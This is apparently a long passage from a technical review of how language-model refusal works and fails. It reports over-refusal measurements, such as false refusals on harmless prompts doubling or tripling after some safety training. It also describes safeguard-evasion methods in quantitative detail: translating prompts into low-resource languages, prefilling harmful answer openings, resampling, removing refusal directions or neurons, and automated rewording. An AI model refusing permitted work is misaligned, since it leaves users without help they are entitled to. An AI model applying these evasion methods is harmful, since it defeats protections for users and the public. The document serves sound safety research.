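Translation is a useful test because it changes every word of a request while mostly keeping the harm. Aziz and colleagues used machine translation to put 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts into 23 languages. They classed languages as high-resource if they made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and low-resource if they made up less than 0.1%. On average, the three models tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. Refusals of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages stayed at around 10%.

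The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The direction computed from high-resource languages separated the two with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful prompts had lower projections onto this direction than they did in high-resource languages. AUC only compares prompts within a language, so it can't detect a shift that affects harmful and harmless prompts equally, even though such a shift can change which prompts exceed a fixed threshold.

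Judging from the refusal rates, the average margin fell by roughly 1.6 standard deviations on Qwen, 1.1 on Gemma and 1.4 on Llama, assuming projections follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups of languages.

Aziz and colleagues then tried to correct for the shift. They trained a classifier on the activations, adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and added the harm direction to every prompt it classified as harmful. (They removed the direction from the others.)

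| Harmful prompts in low-resource languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the unmodified model | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Refused after the correction | 62.6% | 90.8% | 48.0% |
| Direction added, but still not refused | 25.3% | 0.6% | 26.2% |

For Gemma, a shifted projection seems to explain most of the gap, since the model refused nearly every prompt when the direction was added. With the direction added, Qwen still did not refuse 30% of prompts, and Llama did not refuse 39%. Either the added amount was too small for those prompts, or refusal in these two models depends on something besides this projection.

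They also measured how far each prompt was from the classifier's threshold. The scores have different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Average distance from the threshold | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, newly refused | 0.460 | 0.551 | 0.394 |
| Harmful, still not refused | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.319 |
| Harmless, newly refused | 0.342 | 0.353 | 0.419 |
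| Harmless, still answered | 0.526 | 1.120 | 0.703 |

On all three models, the prompts with wrong outcomes were closer to the threshold, as the margin model predicts. But this threshold belongs to the added classifier, not to the model's own decision to refuse. The distances also don't show which side of the threshold a prompt is on. Nearly 94% of Gemma's remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless, so Gemma's distance of 0.276 mostly measures how far those prompts were on the wrong side. A more direct measurement would estimate the threshold from the model's own refusals and give each prompt a positive or negative margin.

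The low refusal rates don't directly measure harm either. The judge had instructions to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language answers as non-refusals, and small models probably produce more of these in languages that were rare in their training data.

The evidence that models still recognise harm in these languages is also weaker than the AUC suggests. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different test sets with different topics, so the direction may partly separate topics. Ifebi and colleagues avoided this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same structure and differs in a single phrase. They found that harm was still easy to detect in languages with moderate resources, even where the models often failed to refuse, but that detection fell to near chance in late layers for two of the lowest-resource languages. For one of those two, Aziz and colleagues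 found harm detectable in middle layers of two of the same models. Whether the difference comes from the prompts or the layers, the claim that models recognise harm but fail to refuse is best supported for languages with moderate resources.

### Whether one direction means shallow training

Because a single direction can switch refusal off, safety training looks like a thin addition to the model. This is a weakness in open-weight models, where anyone with the weights can make such a change. Users of a chat product can't edit activations and can only move the projection by changing the text, so their chances of avoiding a refusal depend on the margin, not on the number of directions.

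If rewordings shift the projection as in the model above, refusal that depends on a single direction with a margin of $5\sigma$ fails for about three in ten million rewordings. If refusal instead depended on five independent checks, each with a margin of $1\sigma$, and the model answered only when all five failed, it would answer about one in 10,000 rewordings, or roughly 350 times as many.

Some kind of single direction is also unavoidable. In its last step, a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations by a list of numbers for that token. Apart from a rescaling step, the log-odds between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer are therefore a projection onto one direction, however the model reached its decision. A direction that works in the middle layers and across many topics is more informative, but it still shows only where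 the decision passes through, not what went into it. A model that detects forbidden words and a model that carefully assesses likely harm could both refuse through one direction, and removing it would stop both from refusing.

The gap between recognising harm and refusing is better evidence about semantic depth. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal alone. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after further training taught the models to accept harmful instructions. These models had information that would have supported a broader refusal basin, but their refusals did not fully use it.

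Researchers could measure how often this happens by taking a pool of paraphrases that all keep the harm and recording the harm projection, the refusal projection and the refusal probability for each one. If both projections fall before the model starts to answer, the model no longer detects the harm in the reworded prompt. If only the refusal projection falls, the model still detects the harm, but this does not lead to refusal. If the model starts to answer while both projections stay high, whether it refuses depends on something that neither direction captures.

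## How many tokens into the answer refusal training reaches

A model chooses each token of its answer separately, so it could start to comply with a harmful request and still refuse a sentence later. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly doesn't teach models to do this. They called such alignment shallow because it leaves a model's behavior after the first few tokens much as it was after pretraining.

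### Comparing two models token by token

Their first piece of evidence compares a safety-trained model with its pretrained version. Take a harmful prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, and feed both to the two models. At each position $t$, each model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The per-token KL divergence measures how far apart these probabilities are:

$$D_t = \sum_v P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

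Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The divergence is 0 if the two models make identical predictions.

Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. In both the Llama 2 and Gemma families, the trained model's predictions diverged from the pretrained model's much more over the first few tokens of these answers than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the pretrained one would.

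A low divergence late in the answer doesn't prove that the model can't recover, so recovery has to be tested directly. Suppose that at every token late in the answer, the trained model has a 2% chance of breaking off into a refusal, compared with 0.01% for the pretrained model. If nothing else differs, $D_t$ is only about 0.09 at each of these tokens, compared with about 4.3 at a first token where the trained model starts a refusal with probability 96% and the pretrained model with probability 1%. The later tokens would look almost unchanged on a graph, yet a 2% chance per token adds up to an 87% chance of refusing within 100 tokens.

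### Writing the start of the answer

Researchers who run a model themselves can write the first tokens of its answer and let it continue. Qi and colleagues did this to steer models both toward refusing and toward complying.

The first experiment used pretrained models with no safety training and began their answers with a refusal. The most effective opening, "I apologize, but I cannot", cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma 7B, which is below the safety-trained Gemma's 2.1%. The models had evidently learned in pretraining that a text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its measured effect just by making the opening more likely.

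They then gave the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The second row of the table comes from a remedy described below.

| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| Harmful answers, after recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Without a supplied opening, the original model gave harmful answers at most 1.5% of the time. Supplying five harmful tokens removed most of this protection. But the rate of harmful answers then levelled off, and more than 40% of answers were still not harmful after 40 harmful tokens, so "a few tokens deep" slightly overstates how shallow refusal training is, even for this model.

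Most users of a chat product can't write the start of the model's answer, but they can ask repeatedly, and a sample may by chance open without a refusal. When Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings, 54.9% of the same instructions got a harmful answer.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that the training examples leave out answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway, because people don't write example answers that way. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

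Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens. For a training token with probability $p$, the penalty $-\ln p$ pushes the token's score up in proportion to $1 - p$. A pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, so the push there is strong. After "I cannot fulfill your", the next word is already likely, so the push is weak. They prove that if the later tokens are nearly certain, training leaves the model's predictions at those positions close to where they started.

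Lyu and colleagues measured average probabilities of around 0.5 for the later tokens, which would only halve the push. In supervised training, the later tokens of a refusal always follow the earlier ones, so even a strong push there would teach the model to finish refusals, not to abandon harmful answers. The lack of examples that abandon a harmful answer seems to be the better explanation for supervised training. The mathematical argument matters more for preference training, where the rejected answers are often harmful and the model sees harmful text at late positions.

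Ordinary training can affect tokens some way into the answer. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, took three open models with their refusals removed and retrained them on preference pairs. They then measured how much less probable each token of a harmful answer had become. Between tokens 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered the log-probability by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Their own method, which moves from the easiest pairs to harder ones in three stages, lowered it by 9.0.

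| Harmful answers after a harmful opening | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Easy-to-hard training | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Standard DPO had a large effect on late tokens but still left failure rates of 34% to 60%. A model that has learned to make one harmful text improbable can still give the same help in other words. Token probabilities therefore don't measure how often the model recovers, which is what matters to users.

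### Training on recovery

Qi and colleagues' main remedy is to train the model on the missing examples. They took 256 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model was given between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to continue with the refusal. The resulting text reads oddly because the harmful answer breaks off mid-sentence, but training on it lowered the rates in the table above to below 5%. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

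A second remedy protects the opening of the answer during later fine-tuning by penalising changes to the first five tokens much more than changes to the rest. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This supports the diagnosis that refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens, because protecting five of them preserved nearly all of the safety that the test could detect.

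Recovery training works best in situations similar to those it covers. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, so that the answer started safely and then turned harmful. They compared three ways of further training Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
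|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from passages inside refusals | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row shows that more refusals of the usual kind don't help. The second shows that a model trained to recover from harmful openings recovers less reliably when the harmful text comes later, even if the answer started with a refusal. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth alone is an incomplete goal and that a model should also learn to stop producing harmful text wherever it begins. Users can't normally insert harmful text into a model's answer, so the test is better evidence of what the model has learned than of an everyday risk.

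### Any-Depth Alignment

Another approach uses what the model already computes, without changing its weights. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) reinserted the assistant header partway through an answer and read the model's activations there. This header is the short series of markers that chat software places before each answer.

Activations from harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt. As the answer progressed, they separated more clearly at the inserted header but became harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token. A linear classifier on the header's activations was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families.

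The method comes in two versions. In the first, software pauses the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. At each pause, it inserts the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on a side branch. If these contain a refusal, the refusal replaces the rest of the answer. The second version skips the extra writing and stops the answer if the classifier detects harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested both with long harmful answers from a GPT model trained to misbehave. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B-it, or a filter monitoring its output, stopped such an answer after 500 tokens, averaged over four test sets.

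| Method | Stopped |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.4% |
| Recovery training | 56% |
| Inserted header, model writes on | 87% |
| Separate safety model (Granite Guardian) | 98% |
| Inserted header, classifier | 99.9% |

The recovery-trained model still stops more than half the time at 500 tokens, which is deeper than the 100 tokens in the original recipe but far from reliable. The first version also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a model with closed weights. It refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, and inserting the header raised this to over 95%, even after 500 tokens.

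Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an innate alignment that exists at any depth and only needs unlocking. The results also fit a more modest explanation. The header marks the start of an answer, where safety training taught the model to refuse, so inserting it gives the model another first token, this time with several hundred tokens of harmful text in its context. Refusal can stay shallow under this explanation, because the method adds more points where the model can start refusing.

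The classifier's success shows that the model represents harm in the text it has already written. Safety training may have little to do with this, since any model that understands the text should be able to represent its harm, and Granite Guardian detects nearly as much from the text alone. Running the same classifier on pretrained models would help show whether the representation comes from safety training or from understanding text in general.

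The reported false-alarm rates also aren't directly comparable. On XSTest's safe prompts, the classifier version scored 0.4% and the unmodified model 14.0%, but the first figure includes only the classifier's own alarms, and a user would also encounter the model's ordinary refusals. Each check takes only about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length, but the classifier protects people only if the operator controls the software that runs the model.

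### ShallowDefend

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the opening of an answer determines the rest, and try to put a better decision there. Their model first writes a line assessing what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a line saying COMPLY or REFUSE, then its reply. They trained it with reinforcement learning on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns, mixed with an equal number of harmless ones. The reward is 1 if the model's final decision matches the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless, and the model also writes a reply. In another version, a judge model scores the reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe.

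| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Safe replies, new format without training | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Safe replies, after training | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| False refusals on XSTest, original model | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| False refusals on XSTest, after training | 20.4% | 26.4% |

The safety rates are averages over five sets of multi-turn conversations, and the figures for the trained models are for the rule-based reward. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but false refusals doubled on one model and more than tripled on the other. Both trained models refused more than half of a harder set of harmless prompts. Some of the safety gain therefore comes from refusing more prompts overall, including harmless ones.

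They also report a per-token divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the new format. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. They take this as proof that training moved the safety decision out of the opening words. But they measured the divergence on replies by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision. They took the position of the decision on their graph from other texts, so the peak can't show that the two models differ at the decision.

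Their experiments with forced decisions are more informative. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained version safe on all 104 test conversations, just as a refusal opening does for a pretrained model. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained version mostly unsafe, while the trained versions stayed far safer. One trained Llama model was about as safe with a forced COMPLY as when it generated its own decision, so something besides the written decision must also control that model's replies.

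Finally, they forced the REFUSE decision and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. A few tokens of that reply removed most of the untrained version's safety. The trained Llama model resisted short passages and weakened gradually as they got longer, but the trained Qwen3 model did little better than the untrained one after longer passages. The decision comes later in the text than an ordinary refusal, but the safety of the reply that follows it can still be shallow.

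### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models reason in text before they answer, which should give them a chance to detect harm and change course. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether four open models do this. A linear classifier on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at its end. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal is already determined at the last tokens before the answer.

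Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. The remaining uncertainty is $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers that are refusals, and it runs from 0 to 1. It averaged below 0.2 once the model had written 20% of its reasoning. For a single piece of reasoning, a value of 0.2 means about 95% of the answers agree. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches had no measurable effect on the outcome.

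Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision can be a good one, since many requests are easy to classify. More worryingly, reasoning didn't improve the decisions overall. Switching it on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model got better on both harmful and harmless requests.

Whether a model refuses can also change at the end of its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that the internal signal for refusal drops sharply in the last few tokens of reasoning in models that do badly on safety tests, but hardly at all in Phi and Qwen3 models. Two of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested come from those families, so their finding that the decision is early and stable may not hold for models that do worse on safety tests.

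*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small medical study, measures signs of safety concern separately from signs of refusal. The model refused 14 requests. While it processed the prompt, signs of a safety concern appeared in 11 of them, but signs of refusal appeared in only five. Once the answer began, signs of refusal appeared in all 14. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared but the model complied.

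Reasoning models also tend to continue whatever reasoning they are given. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four DeepSeek-based models the first 200 words of reasoning from a much less safe model. Their share of safe answers fell by an average of 21 percentage points. Reasoning from a safer model raised the share in the weaker models by an average of 20 points. This sensitivity can be useful. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), a correction in the first one to three steps of reasoning was usually enough to make the whole answer safe.

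Several groups have tried to train models to recover from errors in their reasoning. Most of the methods that Ri and colleagues tested reduced one kind of error but increased another. One lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its false refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. Peng and colleagues did better by training models to recover both from unsafe reasoning on harmful prompts and from overcautious reasoning on harmless ones. Safety scores rose by 12.3% on plain harmful prompts and 21.0% on disguised ones compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and helpfulness rose by 7.8% on harmless prompts that tend to trigger false refusals. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the model to recover from unsafe reasoning that it produced itself during training, on the grounds that another model's mistakes may not resemble its own.

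### A deep refusal can have a narrow basin

To connect token depth with the breadth of a refusal basin, let $a$ be the chance that a model opens with a refusal, and $r$ the chance that it recovers after opening with compliance. If the model never abandons a refusal, its refusal probability is

$$p = a + (1-a)\,r$$

Two invented models with the same refusal probability on a harmful prompt can behave very differently elsewhere.

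| | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal, $a$ | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Recovers after a compliant opening, $r$ | 0 | 0.80 |
| Refusal probability on the original prompt | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Refusal probability when a tester writes a compliant opening | 0 | 0.80 |
| Refusal probability after rewording, $r$ unchanged | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Refusal probability after rewording, $r$ falls to 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

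The rewording lowers the log-odds of a refusal opening by 3.9 in both models. If harmful content in the deep model's own answer triggers its recovery, the rewording shouldn't affect $r$ much, and the deep model has the broader basin. If recovery depends on the same suspicious words in the prompt as the refusal opening does, the rewording weakens both, and the deep model has the narrower basin.

A shallow model can also have a broad basin. If its chance $p$ of opening with a refusal stays at 0.98 for every rewording, editing the prompt alone won't reveal that it can't recover once an answer starts without a refusal. Heverin's rewordings and the maps of failures measure only $p$, so they can't distinguish such a model from a deep one.

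Some experiments suggest that training refusal deeper into the answer also helps against attacks the training did not include. After Llama-2-7B-Chat received recovery training, the success rate of attacks that add optimised text to the prompt fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one test set and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. Lyu and colleagues report a fall from 34.5% to 2.5% for their own recovery training, but they compared it with the original model rather than one trained on plain refusals, so the extra refusal examples may explain part of the fall.

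Gemma-2-9B-it is a counterexample. Its recovery-trained version stopped more than half of the harmful answers at 500 tokens, while the original stopped almost none. But when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts automatically, 94% of the attacks succeeded on the recovery-trained version and 92% on the original.

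## How the training method changes the internal form of refusal

Models trained with different methods can refuse at similar rates but work differently inside. Refusal may depend on a single direction or a few dozen components in one model, and on much of the network in another. Several studies treat concentrated refusal as a weakness, and it clearly is one when someone can edit the model, because there is less to remove. Few of these studies tested whether it also narrows the refusal basin, so that rewording a request gets an answer more often.

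### Repetitive openings and stable rank

The refusals in training data tend to open with the same few words. Andrey Labunets, in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps explain why one direction can control refusal. Suppose a training example pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal whose first token is $r$. The change in the model's final activations that raises the probability of $r$ fastest points along

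$$w_r - \sum_v p_v w_v$$

Here $w_v$ is the list of numbers the model uses to score token $v$, and $p_v$ is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal starts with "I", the first term is the same for every harmful prompt, so training pushes their activations in a similar direction. The directions vary more when refusals start with different tokens.

Labunets measures concentration by stable rank. Each harmful prompt's activations, minus the average for harmless prompts, form an arrow. With these arrows as the rows of a matrix $M$, the stable rank is

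$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank is the total squared length of the arrows divided by the most squared length that any single direction can capture. If three prompts have the arrow (1, 0) and a fourth has (0, 1), the total squared length is 4 and the horizontal direction captures 3, so the stable rank is 4/3, or about 1.33. Four identical arrows would give 1, and four equally long arrows at right angles to one another would give 4.

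The same formula applies to the first tokens of the refusals if each distinct token is treated as a vector at right angles to the others. The stable rank is then 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. If three-quarters of refusals start with "I", the stable rank is again 1.33.

Labunets studied OLMo 2 1B, a small model from Ai2. Across several sets of 60 harmful prompts, the activations had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, so one direction captured about a third or more of their total squared length. The low ranks may partly reflect topic rather than refusal, because any consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts lowers the stable rank.

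One experiment left the model's weights unchanged and compared sets of 80 harmful prompts. In some sets, the dataset's refusals all opened the same way, while in others they had up to 16 different openings. In the sets with more varied refusals, the activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction had less effect. But the model had not trained on these refusals during the experiment, and its own refusals varied much less than the dataset's. Both results may be due to more varied prompts in those sets.

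In a better test, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with each version using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings equally often, and compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the time. Versions with more openings had higher stable ranks and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the direction. The largest loss at any point in training was 55 percentage points (22 refusals) with eight openings and 37.5 points (15 refusals) with 16. With only 40 questions, the effect could be real but its size is uncertain. The loss also shrank in both versions as training continued.

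Stable rank can't be the whole explanation. In Ai2's released checkpoints of the model, a direction that controls refusal is present after supervised training and points almost the same way after preference training. Removing it eliminates far more refusals after preference training, even though the stable ranks at both stages are similar. Labunets also removed only one direction at a time, but someone with the weights could remove several.

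### Three training methods on three models

Nguyen and colleagues compared whole training methods instead of one property of the refusals. They trained the pretrained versions of three models, each in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second was the same method applied to answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which teaches the model to imitate a chosen answer while raising its odds relative to a rejected one.

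They tested each version on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which present harmful requests in seven forms, one of them direct. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. They measured false refusals on 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
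| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained only | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained only | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
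| Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on every model and both tests, although its lead over training with reasoning on Qwen3 was only half a point on StrongREJECT. Ordinary supervised training produced more false refusals than ORPO and still let more attacks succeed, so ORPO's advantage doesn't come just from refusing more prompts of every kind. Training with reasoning caused the fewest false refusals on Gemma and Qwen3. The false refusal rates come from phrase matching, so they may be too low.

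An average can also hide a narrow gap in a refusal basin. One kind of text encoding got harmful answers from the ORPO version of Qwen3 on 11 of 60 prompts (18.3%). The overall rate was 3.8%, or 16 successes, and more than two-thirds of those came from that encoding.

Nguyen and colleagues say that only the training objective varied, but the training data also differed. The two supervised methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts that seem to have come entirely from a safety dataset. ORPO may therefore have done better because a higher share of its examples were about safety, or because only ORPO was trained with rejected answers. The resulting models also differed in capability. On a four-option knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%, the Llama versions scored 35.5% after supervised training, 31.5% after supervised training with reasoning,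 and 28.5% after ORPO.

### Spread over layers, but not over components

Nguyen and colleagues measured how refusal developed across the layers of each version. At every layer, they took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts and divided it by the typical size of the activations there. In the supervised and ORPO versions of Llama and Qwen3, this difference peaked in the middle layers and then declined. In the reasoning versions, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. They interpret this as reasoning spreading the refusal signal over more layers. A simpler contributing reason may be that these models usually write some reasoning before they refuse, so they have less need to settle on a refusal by the end of the prompt.

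A signal that is spread across layers can still depend heavily on one component. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how far this moved the model from refusing towards answering. The effect is 1 if the swap closes the whole gap between the two prompts, 0 if it does nothing, and negative if it strengthens refusal.

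In the reasoning version of Llama, swapping a single feed-forward block in the last layer had an effect of 0.90. In the supervised version, the largest effect was −0.33 and came from an attention head, so that head worked against refusal. In the ORPO version, the effects were spread over several feed-forward blocks. On Gemma, the effects were even in the supervised and ORPO versions, between 0.24 and 0.47 for every component tested, but uneven in the reasoning version.

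Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training faces a trilemma. They want refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that can increase without reducing capability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, local edits. None of the methods provided all three. For example, adding a modest amount of the refusal direction to the supervised version of Llama cut its knowledge test score from 35.5% to 16.5%, and doubling the amount cut it to zero.

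The ORPO version of Gemma comes closer to meeting all three goals than the word "trilemma" suggests. Its refusal was evenly distributed, and subtracting the refusal direction at several layers lowered false refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%. Attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, and the knowledge score stayed at 45%. Editing a single attention head failed, and false refusals rose slightly. This nearly follows from refusal being distributed, because if no component matters much, editing one can't change much. The first and third goals therefore conflict almost by definition if a local edit is limited to one head, but much less if it can cover a few layers.

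### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for refusal in even smaller parts, the neurons that make up feed-forward blocks. They work at the security company Palo Alto Networks. For each harmful prompt, they calculated a gap: the average score of tokens that typically begin a refusal minus the average score of tokens that begin a compliant answer. They then misspelled key words in the prompt and ran it again. The importance of neuron $n$ is

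$$I_n = c_n \,\Delta a_n$$

where $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs, and $c_n$ is how much the gap moves for each unit of that activation. A neuron ranks high only if it both reacts to the misspelling and affects the choice of first token. The ranking takes two runs per prompt, whereas testing every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands.

Qwen3-4B has 350,208 feed-forward neurons. The 50 that ranked highest were all in the last seven of its 36 layers. Switching them off shrank the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 56.6% on 200 new ones. Switching off 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%. On 520 harmful prompts, switching off the top 50 changed the format of 80% of the responses.

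When the model changed its response format, it rarely complied with the harmful request. In 296 cases, it warned that the act was illegal or unethical instead of giving its usual "I'm unable to assist with that request." It complied in three cases, or 0.6%, and included disclaimers in those answers. Another 96 responses were unclear, and some began an article or story on the requested subject before changing course. The rate of at least partly harmful answers could therefore be higher than 0.6%, but no higher than 19% if the other labels are right.

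Liu and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with this. After the same edit, they count the model as complying with 12 of 14 prompts it normally refused. The definitions probably differ, because a simple check could easily count a warning without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. The scoring method can change results that much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same kind of attack, requests in low-resource languages, at 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% with a judge model.

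In a blog post, Unit 42, the company's threat research team, gives the 80% figure but not the three in 520. It describes refusal as a thin layer that an attacker could disable, and recommends the company's external filters. The full results support the narrower claim that a small set of late neurons largely determines whether the model uses its standard refusal wording, and that most of its unwillingness to help remains without them.

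Liu and colleagues attribute the surviving warnings to pretraining. They found that a related pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, already favored refusal tokens slightly, with a gap of about 4, compared with about 16 after safety training. But the warnings could also come from safety training that works through components other than the 50 neurons they identified. When they compared the weights of the two versions, the largest changes were all in the attention components, and the weights of the 50 neurons had not changed noticeably. The neurons seem to turn an earlier decision into words. Running the pretrained version of Qwen3-4B on the same 520 prompts would help show where the warnings come from.

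Unit 42 also proposes a quick way to predict how much switching off neurons will reduce the gap. The method divides the last feed-forward block's contribution to the gap by the contribution from earlier layers. Across 13 models, this ratio explained 81% of the variation in how far the gap fell. Unit 42 suggests using it as a safety fragility score, which would let security teams compare models without attacking them.

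The ratio predicts the effect of removing neurons, which differs from the effect of changing a prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, switching off neurons did not change the gap at any dose, so by this standard its refusals are very robust. Yet most of the rewritten prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried got past them.

### Whether concentration predicts fragility to rewording

None of these studies measured concentration in a set of models and then counted how often those models refused ordinary paraphrases. The closest evidence comes from two studies that used attack prompts, and their results support different conclusions.

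In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, how concentrated refusal is in a few components poorly predicts how well a model resists attacks. Refusal was evenly distributed in both the supervised and ORPO versions of Gemma, but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time on the supervised version and 3.4% on the ORPO version. On Llama, the reasoning version depended heavily on one feed-forward block but still resisted StrongREJECT far better than the supervised version, where no single component had such a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues credit the even distribution in Gemma's ORPO version for its resistance to role-play and similar attacks, but those attacks succeeded about half the time or more on the supervised version, which had the same even distribution.

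Evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that deliberately changed how concentrated refusal was in a model's attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that switching off a modest number of heads made four open models much more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers then trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half the heads, so that refusal could not depend on a small group of them. They also trained on harmless examples with all heads active, which preserved each model's other behaviour.

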